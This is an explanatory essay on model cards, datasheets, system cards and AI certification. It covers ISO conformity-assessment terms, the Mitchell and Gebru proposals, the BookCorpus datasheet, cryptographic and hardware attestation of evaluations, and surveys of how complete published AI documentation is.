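# Model cards, datasheets and ethical certification of AI systems: what they can and cannot establish

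## The basic terms: claim, standard, assessment, certificate

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often publish documents about what they have made. A model card is a short structured document that a developer publishes with a trained model, covering its intended uses, measured performance and limits. A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer questions about why and how they built it, what it contains and how others may use it. A system card is a developer's longer report on a deployed AI system, including safety tests and safeguards. There is also a growing trade in certificates, in which an outside body states that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets ethical requirements such as fairness or human oversight.

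Model cards, datasheets and certificates are all statements that somebody makes and hopes others will rely on. The evidence behind them varies a good deal, and people who work in testing and certification have established terms for these differences. Most of the terms come from ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), a list of definitions that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly.

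### Five statements about one product

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. An employer with four hundred applications for one post wants a shortlist, and also wants to know that the software does not push women down the list. The company, here the vendor, might offer the employer any of these statements (the wording and the figures are invented):

| What the employer reads | Who issues it | Term |
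|---|---|---|
| "Our software treats women and men alike." | The vendor | Claim |
| "On 10,000 past applications, version 4 shortlisted 30% of the women and 33% of the men." | Whoever ran the test | Test result |
| "We declare that version 4 meets the selection-rate requirement." | The vendor | Self-declaration |
| "We certify that version 4 meets the selection-rate requirement." | An independent certifier | Certificate |
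| "This certifier is competent and impartial in certifying such software." | An accreditation body | Accreditation |

ISO/IEC 17029, a standard for bodies that check claims (ISO, 2019), defines a claim as "information declared by the client", where the client is whoever asks for the check. A claim can be a report, a declaration or a project plan, but it should be specific enough for a checker to evaluate it consistently. "Treats women and men alike" is too vague because it doesn't specify in what respect they are treated alike, or among which applicants.

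The kind of check depends on the tense of the claim. If the vendor writes that the software shortlisted women and men at similar rates last year, a checker can carry out verification, which confirms that the claim is true. If the vendor writes that the software will do so at the employer's firm, the checker can offer only validation, which confirms that the claim is plausible, given the assumptions and methods behind it. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else, trying out a model on held-back data during development.)

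The ISO vocabulary defines testing as the "determination of one or more characteristics" of an object by a set procedure. The vendor's test yields two percentages. It does not establish whether a gap of three points is acceptable, because that depends on a limit that someone has to set. It also does not establish whether equal shortlisting rates are what the employer means by fairness. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after.

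The limit is what ISO calls a specified requirement, a "need or expectation that is stated", or criterion for short. ISO's definition covers both detailed criteria (the rate for women must be at least nine-tenths of the rate for men) and general ones (the software must treat applicants fairly). Criteria appear in laws, technical specifications and standards. A standard has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A vendor's own ethics principles are therefore not a standard, though they can contain criteria.

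### From assessment to certificate

Conformity assessment covers any "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Someone selects what to examine, for instance a sample of past applications, and determines its characteristics by a test, an inspection or an audit. Someone then reviews whether this evidence is adequate and decides whether it shows that the software meets the criterion. If it does, the last step is attestation, which means issuing a statement to that effect.

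The name of the statement depends on who issues it. The first party is the provider of the product, and its attestation is called a declaration, or self-declaration. Work by a consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still first-party work. The second party is anyone with a user's interest in the product, such as the employer. ISO also includes consumer organisations and regulators that enforce product law. The vocabulary has no special word for a second party's attestation. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, and its attestation is called certification. The self-declaration and the certificate in the table can therefore have nearly the same wording and cite the same test, but different parties reviewed the evidence and put their names to the conclusion.

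A certificate's scope specifies which objects and characteristics it covers, for example version 4 of the software but not version 5. To keep the certificate valid, the certifier repeats some of the assessment, a process called surveillance. If the software stops meeting the criterion, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO warns that the assurance conveyed by both self-declarations and certificates "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

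Employers will often meet the phrase "ISO certified", which is wrong because ISO writes standards but issues no certificates. Separate certification bodies issue them, and those bodies can be accredited. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of assessment. The accreditation body examines the certifier and may never have seen the ranking software. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains that the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this work in the United Kingdom. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO tells buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

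For AI, this top layer is recent. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against its AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. That November, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (ITWeb, 2025) reported that the British certifier BSI was the first body to have UKAS accreditation for this work, and that it was also accredited by UKAS's Dutch counterpart, RvA. The chain ends with accreditation bodies, which draw their authority from governments, contracts or simply the market's acceptance.

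Outside the certification trade, people use these words more loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, finds that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" (adversarial testing), "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. "Audit" causes the most confusion. In ISO's usage, an auditor works against requirements set in advance, but a researcher who probes a hiring tool with no fixed criterion may also call the work an audit.

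Bogen sorts such exercises on two scales instead of by name. The first runs from open exploration of possible harms to measurement against a defined benchmark. The second measures independence, and Bogen places only assessors who face no constraint on what they examine or how they describe their findings at the top. A certifier who works to an agreed scope can be a third party in ISO's sense and still fall in the middle of the independence scale.

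### What the statement covers

Two distinctions decide what a statement about AI is a statement about, and buyers can easily miss both.

A model is different from the system built on it. In a hiring product, the model is the trained component that scores the text of an application. The system is everything the employer uses: the model, the application form, the cut-off score below which nobody reads an application, the screen that shows the recruiter the ranking, and the recruiter's freedom to overrule it. If two employers run the same model, a test of the model gives the same result for both, even if one uses the scores to decide the order in which a person reads all the applications and the other uses them to reject nine in ten applications unread.

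*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outputs from outcomes. Outputs, such as benchmark scores, are what a tester can measure under controlled conditions. Outcomes are the effects of a deployed system on people over time, and they depend on who uses it, for what purpose and under what oversight. The paper argues for certification and comes from an organisation that promotes it, the Digital Trust Council, but the distinction does not depend on that argument.

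The other distinction is between the product and the organisation that makes it. A product certificate covers a particular product or system, in a stated version and use. ISO's Guide 28 (2004) describes one arrangement, which starts with tests on samples of the product and an assessment of the maker's quality procedures. The certifier later checks those procedures again and tests further samples from the factory, the open market or both. A management-system certificate covers the procedures alone. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* places that standard in this second group, stating that the object of the assessment is the management system.

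If the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the employer learns that an outside body found the vendor's way of managing AI to be in line with that standard, but learns nothing directly about shortlisting rates. Bureau Veritas, a large certification company, instructs clients that "your certification mark covers your management system, not your products", and that they may have to add an explanation if they show the mark on a web page beside a product. People can confuse marks because they look alike. ISO (2003), in a standard on marks of conformity, notes that they can refer to a product, a management system, a service, a process, a person or an organisation.

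### Accountability and transparency

People who promote documentation and certification often say that these make AI developers accountable. The word needs a definition strict enough that the statement could be false. The political scientist Mark Bovens gave one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), while studying the institutions of the European Union. Under this definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain its conduct to that forum and defend it, the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and there may be consequences for the actor. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a single superior.

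Scholars disagree about whether the last element is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because, he argues, this separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". But the definition uses "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still win redress for people, and because forums sometimes reward an actor. The consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act. The obligation can also be informal or even self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits.

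Transparency differs from accountability. A vendor that publishes its test results online is being transparent, but nobody in particular has to examine them, the vendor need not answer questions, and bad results need not have consequences. Bovens treats openness as an important precondition of accountability, since a forum needs information, but as insufficient by itself. If the employer's contract lets it demand an explanation of the results and cancel the purchase, the vendor is accountable to the employer, but the contract does not make the vendor accountable to the applicants, who are not party to it.

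### Four questions for any document or certificate

A buyer, a regulator or a rejected applicant can put the same four questions to any of these statements:

- What exactly does the issuer assert?
- On what evidence?
- Who checked it?
- What happens if it is false?

Suppose the vendor produces its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at a sales meeting. The vendor is asserting that its management system meets that standard, within the scope printed on the certificate. The evidence is a certification body's audit of the system, and the employer can find out whether an accreditation body has checked the certifier. If the assertion is false, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but any compensation for the employer depends on contracts and the law. By contrast, the assertion "our software treats women and men alike" is vague, the vendor has offered no evidence for it, and nobody outside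 the company has checked it. If it is untrue, there may still be legal consequences, since many countries penalise misleading advertising and discrimination in hiring.

### Where the idea came from

Certification and documentation both came to AI from older industries. According to ISO, the certification vocabulary grew out of a small number of terms that experts compiled to discuss product certification for "traditional manufactured goods", such as toys and electrical appliances. ISO's committee on conformity assessment decided only in 2000 to give the vocabulary its own document, which it published in 2004. In 2019, the standard on checking claims still listed AI among "potential new applications".

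*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the model card, cites the datasheets that electronics manufacturers supply to show how a component performs under different test conditions. The idea of listing unsuitable uses came partly from the warning labels on food and toys. Disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average, had a precedent in medicine. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required clinical trial results to be broken down by age, race and gender, among other groupings.

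Their immediate reason was that faults in commercial AI systems kept emerging only after release, when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then measured how much worse such systems performed on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with published models gave very little of the information that would have warned users.

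Other researchers were addressing the same gap by proposing documentation for data, under borrowed names: Datasheets for Datasets, Nutrition Labels, Data Statements and Factsheets. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers publish a model card together with one of these, so that readers could look up the model and its data in the same place.

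## What model cards and datasheets record

Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections for a model card, which should fit on one or two pages. The table summarises their example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
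| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Gender and age group |
| Metrics | Four error rates, at one cut-off score |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by gender, by age group and by both together |
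| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type; only two gender categories |

A factor is anything that might change how well the model performs. It can be a group of people, an instrument such as the camera that took the photo, or an environment such as a dimly lit room. Developers should list both the factors they expect to matter and those they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. The smile detector's developers expected skin type to matter but did not test it, because no public dataset of smiles had skin type labels.

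Under "metrics", developers explain which errors they measured and why. The choice of errors can favour one party over another. People who run a surveillance system want few false negatives (faces the system should have matched but didn't), while people under surveillance want few false positives (faces it matched wrongly). Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers report every type of error and explain which they tried hardest to reduce.

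"Model Cards for Model Reporting" sets a stricter standard for evaluation data than for training data. It recommends that developers test on datasets that outsiders can also obtain. If the training data is secret, a basic description of the groups in it is enough, and developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

The intended readers of a model card include engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by the model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues put "general users" at the top of this list in their first draft, but replaced them with machine-learning practitioners in the published paper.

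### What an average hides

The smile detector's false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that it labels as smiling, and its false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong. At the chosen cut-off, all four rates were between 4% and 14%.

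The model's false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, and it missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's overall. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may not suit a diverse audience. They suggest using it where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, as in an app that picks "fun moments" from an album. They also suggest training it further on photos of older men.

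An invented example shows why the card needs results for gender and age together. Suppose the model labels 1,000 faces as smiling:

| Group | "Smiling" labels | Wrong labels | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Older women | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Younger men | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Older men | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

One in five labels is wrong for older men, but the average error rate is only 5.6%. A breakdown by gender alone gives 8% for men, and a breakdown by age alone gives 10.4% for older people. Only a breakdown by both shows that the problem is specific to older men.

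Results for such combinations are called intersectional, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Mitchell and colleagues retell a case Crenshaw wrote about, a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The women the company hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women.

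Finer breakdowns also mean fewer cases in each group. With 100 labels for older men in the invented example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The paper therefore recommends that developers report confidence intervals, which show how much chance could have affected a result.

The paper's other example is a card for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from the Google unit Jigsaw that scores online comments. "Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The testers swapped different identity terms, such as words for sexual orientation, into template sentences to find out whether the term alone changed the score.

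For each identity term, the card reports a figure called pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pinned AUC is the same measure calculated on comments containing one identity term, mixed with a sample of all the comments. If the model gives high scores to harmless comments containing "gay", they outrank some of the toxic comments in the mixture, and the pinned AUC for "gay" falls.

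Version 1 of the classifier had low figures for "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", which matched what some users had already found. The results were more even by version 5, after Jigsaw worked on the problem. A card for version 1 would therefore misinform a user of version 5. Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release. The test was also limited because template sentences cover only a few specific kinds of comment.

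### The questions in a datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, wrote about fifty questions for the creators of a dataset. They fall into seven groups, which roughly follow the dataset's life:

- **Motivation:** why the creators made the dataset, who they were and who paid.
- **Composition:** what each item is, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, which groups of people appear, and what errors or sensitive material the data contains.
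- **Collection process:** how and when the creators obtained the data, what they paid any workers, whether there was an ethical review, and whether the people in the data knew and agreed.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators removed, changed or added, and whether they kept the raw data.
- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset, what else it might be good for, and what nobody should use it for.
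- **Distribution:** who can have the dataset, and under what licence.
- **Maintenance:** who looks after the dataset, whether there is a list of known errors, and what happens to old versions.

Dataset creators should read all the datasheet questions before collecting data, because afterwards it may be too late to ask for consent or find a better sample. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers because they want creators to think about their choices while they can still change them.

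Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions after trials with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early draft had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which teams tended to leave unanswered, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they also stopped asking dataset creators whether they had complied with regulations. They asked instead for relevant facts, such as whether people had consented, so that creators would not have to make legal judgements.

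One of the example datasheets in "Datasheets for Datasets" covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 set of 13,233 news photographs that researchers use to test whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. Its creators did not publish the set's demographic make-up, but other researchers later found that 77.5% of the subjects were male, 83.5% were white and 1.57% were under 20. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a system can recognise children or Black women.

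Gebru and colleagues chose this dataset partly because its creators had documented it so well. They still had to answer "unknown" to the questions about ethical review and whether the people in the photographs had been told about the data collection. They also warn that a completed datasheet is not intended as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

### Four kinds of statement

Model cards and datasheets combine statements that deserve different degrees of trust:

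| Kind of statement | In a model card | In a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Result that others could reproduce | Error rates for each group | Number of items, duplicates, share of each group |
| Fact that only the developer can know | Training methods and secret training data | Funding, pay, consent, cleaning steps |
| Intention | Intended uses and users | Purpose, plans for updates |
| Judgement | Choice of factors and metrics, ethical considerations, caveats | Unsuitable uses, whether a sample is representative |

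Anyone who has the model and the test data can rerun a test and compare results. A reader may infer from a reproducible result how the model performed on that data, but its performance on other data depends on how similar the two datasets are. Many outsiders do not have the model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that résumé screeners and tools for internal police use often have no public interface, so nobody outside can test them.

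Facts about how a developer worked are harder to check, even for specialists. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the questions so that an expert other than the creator can answer them. It drops several because such an expert would rarely know how the creators collected and processed the data. Readers can infer from these entries only that the developer was willing to put them on record. An empty field could mean either that the developer does not know the answer or does not want to give it.

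A reader can learn from a statement of intended use what the developer had in mind, but not whether the model does it well. Excluding a use also doesn't prevent it. The toxicity card rules out fully automated moderation, but a website owner can still set up software to delete every comment above a certain score.

Two honest developers can make different judgements about the same model. The "ethical considerations" section of the smile detector's card states in two short sentences that the faces belong to celebrities and that the researchers inferred nothing new about them. Another developer might have discussed whether the celebrities would object, or whether an employer could use the model to monitor whether shop staff smile. If a card does not mention a risk, the reader cannot tell whether the developer considered it. Mitchell and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to record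 risks they considered but could not assess.

### A datasheet for BookCorpus

The datasheet questions can also expose problems in an existing dataset. Researchers in Toronto and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled BookCorpus in the mid-2010s from free novels on Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. Google used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. BookCorpus's creators had published little more than a paragraph about it and six summary statistics. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) tried to answer the datasheet questions for the dataset as outsiders.

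The creators no longer offered the dataset for download, but Bandy and Vincent obtained the files through a security hole in the website, which they then reported. The numbers of books and words matched the published figures exactly, so the files were probably the original dataset or something very close to it, although Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that BERT was trained on this version.

Answering the datasheet's question about redundancies showed that BookCorpus, which was supposed to contain 11,038 books, had only 7,185 different ones. The rest were copies, mostly because the same book appeared under several genres, and six books appeared five times. Another 98 files were empty. The creators had intended to include only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, so many had probably lost part of their text.

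Bandy and Vincent also found copyright notices in the files, including 220 sentences forbidding readers to redistribute the book for commercial or non-commercial purposes. They conclude that BookCorpus broke the restrictions on many books, but leave the legal details to copyright experts. By 2021, more than 400 of the books were no longer free. The books' authors had not consented to this use, and one told *The Guardian* that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

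The content was also skewed. Romance made up 26% of BookCorpus, compared with 16% of the books on Smashwords in April 2021, though the comparison is rough because the BookCorpus figure includes duplicates and Smashwords had grown in the meantime. BookCorpus also had 600 books about vampires. Bandy and Vincent worry more about what some of the romances contain. One, for readers over 18, was tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent suggest that such books could contribute to gender bias in language models, but they did not test any model for this.

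Most of these findings required only the files, simple software and patience. But Bandy and Vincent could not find out everything the creators did. They had to write "unknown" for who collected the books and how those people were paid, when they collected them, and whether the creators kept the raw data. By the time the datasheet appeared, more than thirty well-known language models had been trained on BookCorpus.

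### Data statements, FactSheets and system cards

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. Data statements cover a narrower range of data than datasheets, and their questions are more specialised. Gebru and colleagues note that it can be useful to record the native language or social background of the people who labelled a text, since a remark that sounds rude to one of them may sound friendly to another. The main readers are researchers and engineers who need to know whose language a system has learned.

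In the same year, IBM researchers proposed FactSheets to describe AI services. The title of their paper calls them "supplier's declarations of conformity", which is close to what ISO calls a self-declaration. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares three documentation formats and explains that a fact sheet covers the whole system in which a model is embedded, with the system's users in mind. Of the three, only FactSheets include measures to keep the system accurate over time. A customer who pays monthly for a service needs to know about these measures, while someone who downloads a fixed model may not.

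A system card also covers a whole product, including its filters and rules for refusing requests, and its readers include outside researchers and regulators as well as customers. *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026), a paper on fairness testing, explains that these extra layers can make a product treat people unequally even if the underlying model has not changed. It cites other researchers' finding that safety filters refuse requests about some nationalities, religions and genders more often than others.

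A system card covers only the developer's own product, not a hiring tool that a recruitment firm later builds on the same model, with settings and staff the developer has never seen. Gebru and colleagues describe the same difficulty in electronics, where seemingly trivial variations in a single component can seriously affect the finished device.

An experiment by Vladimirova and colleagues shows how much a model's behavior can depend on its later use. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women in various jobs. They counted how often its answers contained stereotyped keywords, and took 5% as the level a typical audit would flag. The model exceeded 5% for all four groups when continuing a story, but stayed below 5% for all of them when writing a personnel memo.

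An accurate model card would have warned against this model if it were based on the stories and cleared it if it were based on the memos. The developer could publish both results but cannot test every task later customers will think of, so the firm that builds the hiring tool has to test the finished tool and write its own document.

### Checking the author's word

The people who write these documents could be lying or mistaken. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubt that standard formats could soon prevent misleading results. A developer could invent a score, or test one model and sell another. South and colleagues note that better models can cost more to run, which gives developers a motive to sell a worse one than they tested.

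Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, offers a partial remedy by computing some scores for models that developers send it and signing the results. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) object in *Laminator* that this works only for scores the platform can compute, and only if the developer will hand over whatever the test requires. Computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to prove claims about models and data that must stay secret.

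**Signed credentials** are the simplest. They use digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which scientists sign statements about the quality of their datasets. A model's developer then lists the datasets in a signed bill of materials, like a manufacturer's list of parts. If someone later discredits a dataset, the model's users can find out. A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, so the author can't easily deny having made it, but it does not prove that the statement is true.

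**Hardware attestation** can prove that a computation took place. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner should be unable to tamper with. Software inside it hashes the model and the test data, producing for each a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The software then runs the test, and the chip signs a record of the fingerprints and the result. Engineers call this record an attestation, but it doesn't involve any review by a certifier.

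Duddu and colleagues built a system of this kind, Laminator, to fill in model cards and datasheets. It can prove the share of women in a secret dataset, or that a model was trained on a particular dataset with a particular recipe, so others can check some facts that only the developer could know before. It can also prove a model's accuracy or fairness score. The proof added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test, but the models were small, with fewer than 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *PAL*M* (2026) extends the approach to large language models, which need graphics processors as well as ordinary chips.

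Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used sealed hardware to test a model when its developer and auditor do not trust each other. The developer uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads an encrypted test, and neither can see what the other sent. The result goes into a public register. Later, a user can receive with each answer a proof that it came from the model that got that result. This would also catch an accidental mix-up between versions.

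The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, though they expect newer hardware to narrow the gap. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed area. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version scored 58.9% on the ordinary processor. If a company has the compressed version tested but sells the full one, the proven result applies to a slightly different model from the one it sells.

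Both systems require trust in the company that makes the secure hardware. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have extracted secret keys from such chips, and someone with a stolen key could sign false results.

**Cryptographic proofs** rely on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. South and colleagues used zkSNARKs, short proofs that show a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A developer can use them to show that a model with a given fingerprint produced certain answers on a public test, without revealing the model. The developer can answer a customer first and supply the proof later, or only when the customer demands it. Demanding proofs at random would make it risky to switch models and would take far less computation than proving every answer.

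Producing the proofs is slow, however. For nanoGPT, a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 46 minutes to produce and under three seconds to check. A model that writes text needs a separate proof for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many parameters as nanoGPT. South and colleagues said in 2024 that their system could not yet handle the most advanced models.

A developer can use hardware or cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular result on a particular test, but neither method can show that the test was the right one to run. For example, a proof of the smile detector's error rates would not show how it performs on dark skin, because the test data has no labels for skin type. A developer could also run ten tests and publish a valid proof of only the most flattering result. South and colleagues accept that a proof is only as useful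 as the evaluation behind it.

The software that runs the test can be wrong too. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Laminator could prove that a developer used a program that implements this method, but not that the program was free of bugs. For facts that no computer can calculate, such as where a dataset came from or whether it suits a purpose, Laminator depends on signed certificates from organisations the reader already trusts. Readers still have only the author's word for intentions and ethical judgements.

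Keeping a test secret makes it even harder to judge whether it was the right one. Auditors have good reason to hide the questions, because developers who see them in advance can train a model to pass. But South and colleagues point out that a score on a hidden test means nothing on its own, since readers don't know what it measured. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the public has to trust their choice.

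## How complete and accurate published documentation is

Much of the research on published model cards draws on Hugging Face and its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded ones on 11 January 2026:

| What came with the model | Models | Share |
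|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy lists what users must not do with a model.

The researchers searched the cards for keywords based on a list of AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found words about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and about harmful bias in 183. These counts measure only whether a card mentions a subject, so the sentence "we have not tested this model for bias" would count as a mention of bias. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or the conditions under which the model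 fails.

A keyword can also appear in an unrelated sense. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) searched Hugging Face cards for words related to ethics and read 243 of the results. In 88 of them (36.2%), the text had nothing to do with ethics. The most misleading words were "private", as in "private dataset", and "disclaimer", which often introduced a note that Hugging Face's staff had written the card. The researchers dropped both from their search.

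Among the top 500 models, popularity had little relation to how thoroughly developers documented them, as measured by keyword counts. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in those counts, and the developer's identity mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, did find a strong link between popularity and completeness in 123,013 model cards collected in August 2025. The two results are compatible. All the models in the top 500 are popular, so differences among them reveal little about the gap between famous and obscure models. The larger study also used a different measure, the number of standard fields each card filled in, and included only models with an associated scientific paper. Even among these, cards for text-generating models, by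 far the most common type, tended to be less complete than others.

### Gaps that persist

Cards used to be much rarer. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found non-empty cards for only 39.6% of the 55,280 models and 28.5% of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022. In October 2022, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted 32,111 cards for 74,970 models, or 43%, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

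Liang and colleagues, who also ran an experiment on whether better cards increase downloads, used keywords to detect which sections developers had filled in:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

When developers did report test results, they tended to give one overall score, so readers rarely got the separate results for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to show.

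Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards instead of relying on keywords. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. In 31%, the intended use section had a heading but no text, and in 21.6% the text under "model details" belonged elsewhere. Of the 321 dataset cards they also read, 41% gave licensing information and only 12% had any information about the people who labelled the data.

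More recent cards also cover technical facts much more often than limits and risks. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analysed 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its performance measures and the computing power it needs. Roughly 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, often superficially. These shares are higher than those from 2022, but the samples and methods differ too much to say how far practice has improved.

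Comparing two models is also hard because developers organise their cards differently. The 100 cards had 947 different section names between them, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

### Scoring the largest developers

Many of the best-known models are not open-weight, and their developers publish documentation on their own websites. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. It scored each company on one flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks; and 36 cover what happens after release.

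Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers separately scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average had been 58 in 2024, but this drop overstates the change in what companies disclose, because the researchers had replaced more than half of the indicators, made others stricter and added new companies. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

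The companies disclosed much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |
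| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |

Overlap between training and test data matters because a model that has seen the test questions during training may have memorised the answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers report more on capabilities than on risks because capability results help sell a product, while risk results could help customers sue.

A high score on the index does not show that a company's disclosures are true, because the researchers award points for disclosing information and outsiders often cannot check it. For instance, IBM earned a point for estimating that its model cost $10 million to build. It would have earned the same point for saying $5 million or $20 million, and Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find the cost very difficult to estimate. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the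 supplier that has it.

Accurate figures can also mislead. Meta's model card lists the greenhouse gas emissions from training as 1,999 tons by one accounting method and zero by another, because Meta matches its electricity use with renewable energy and only the second method counts this. Meta published both figures, but either one alone would give a very different impression.

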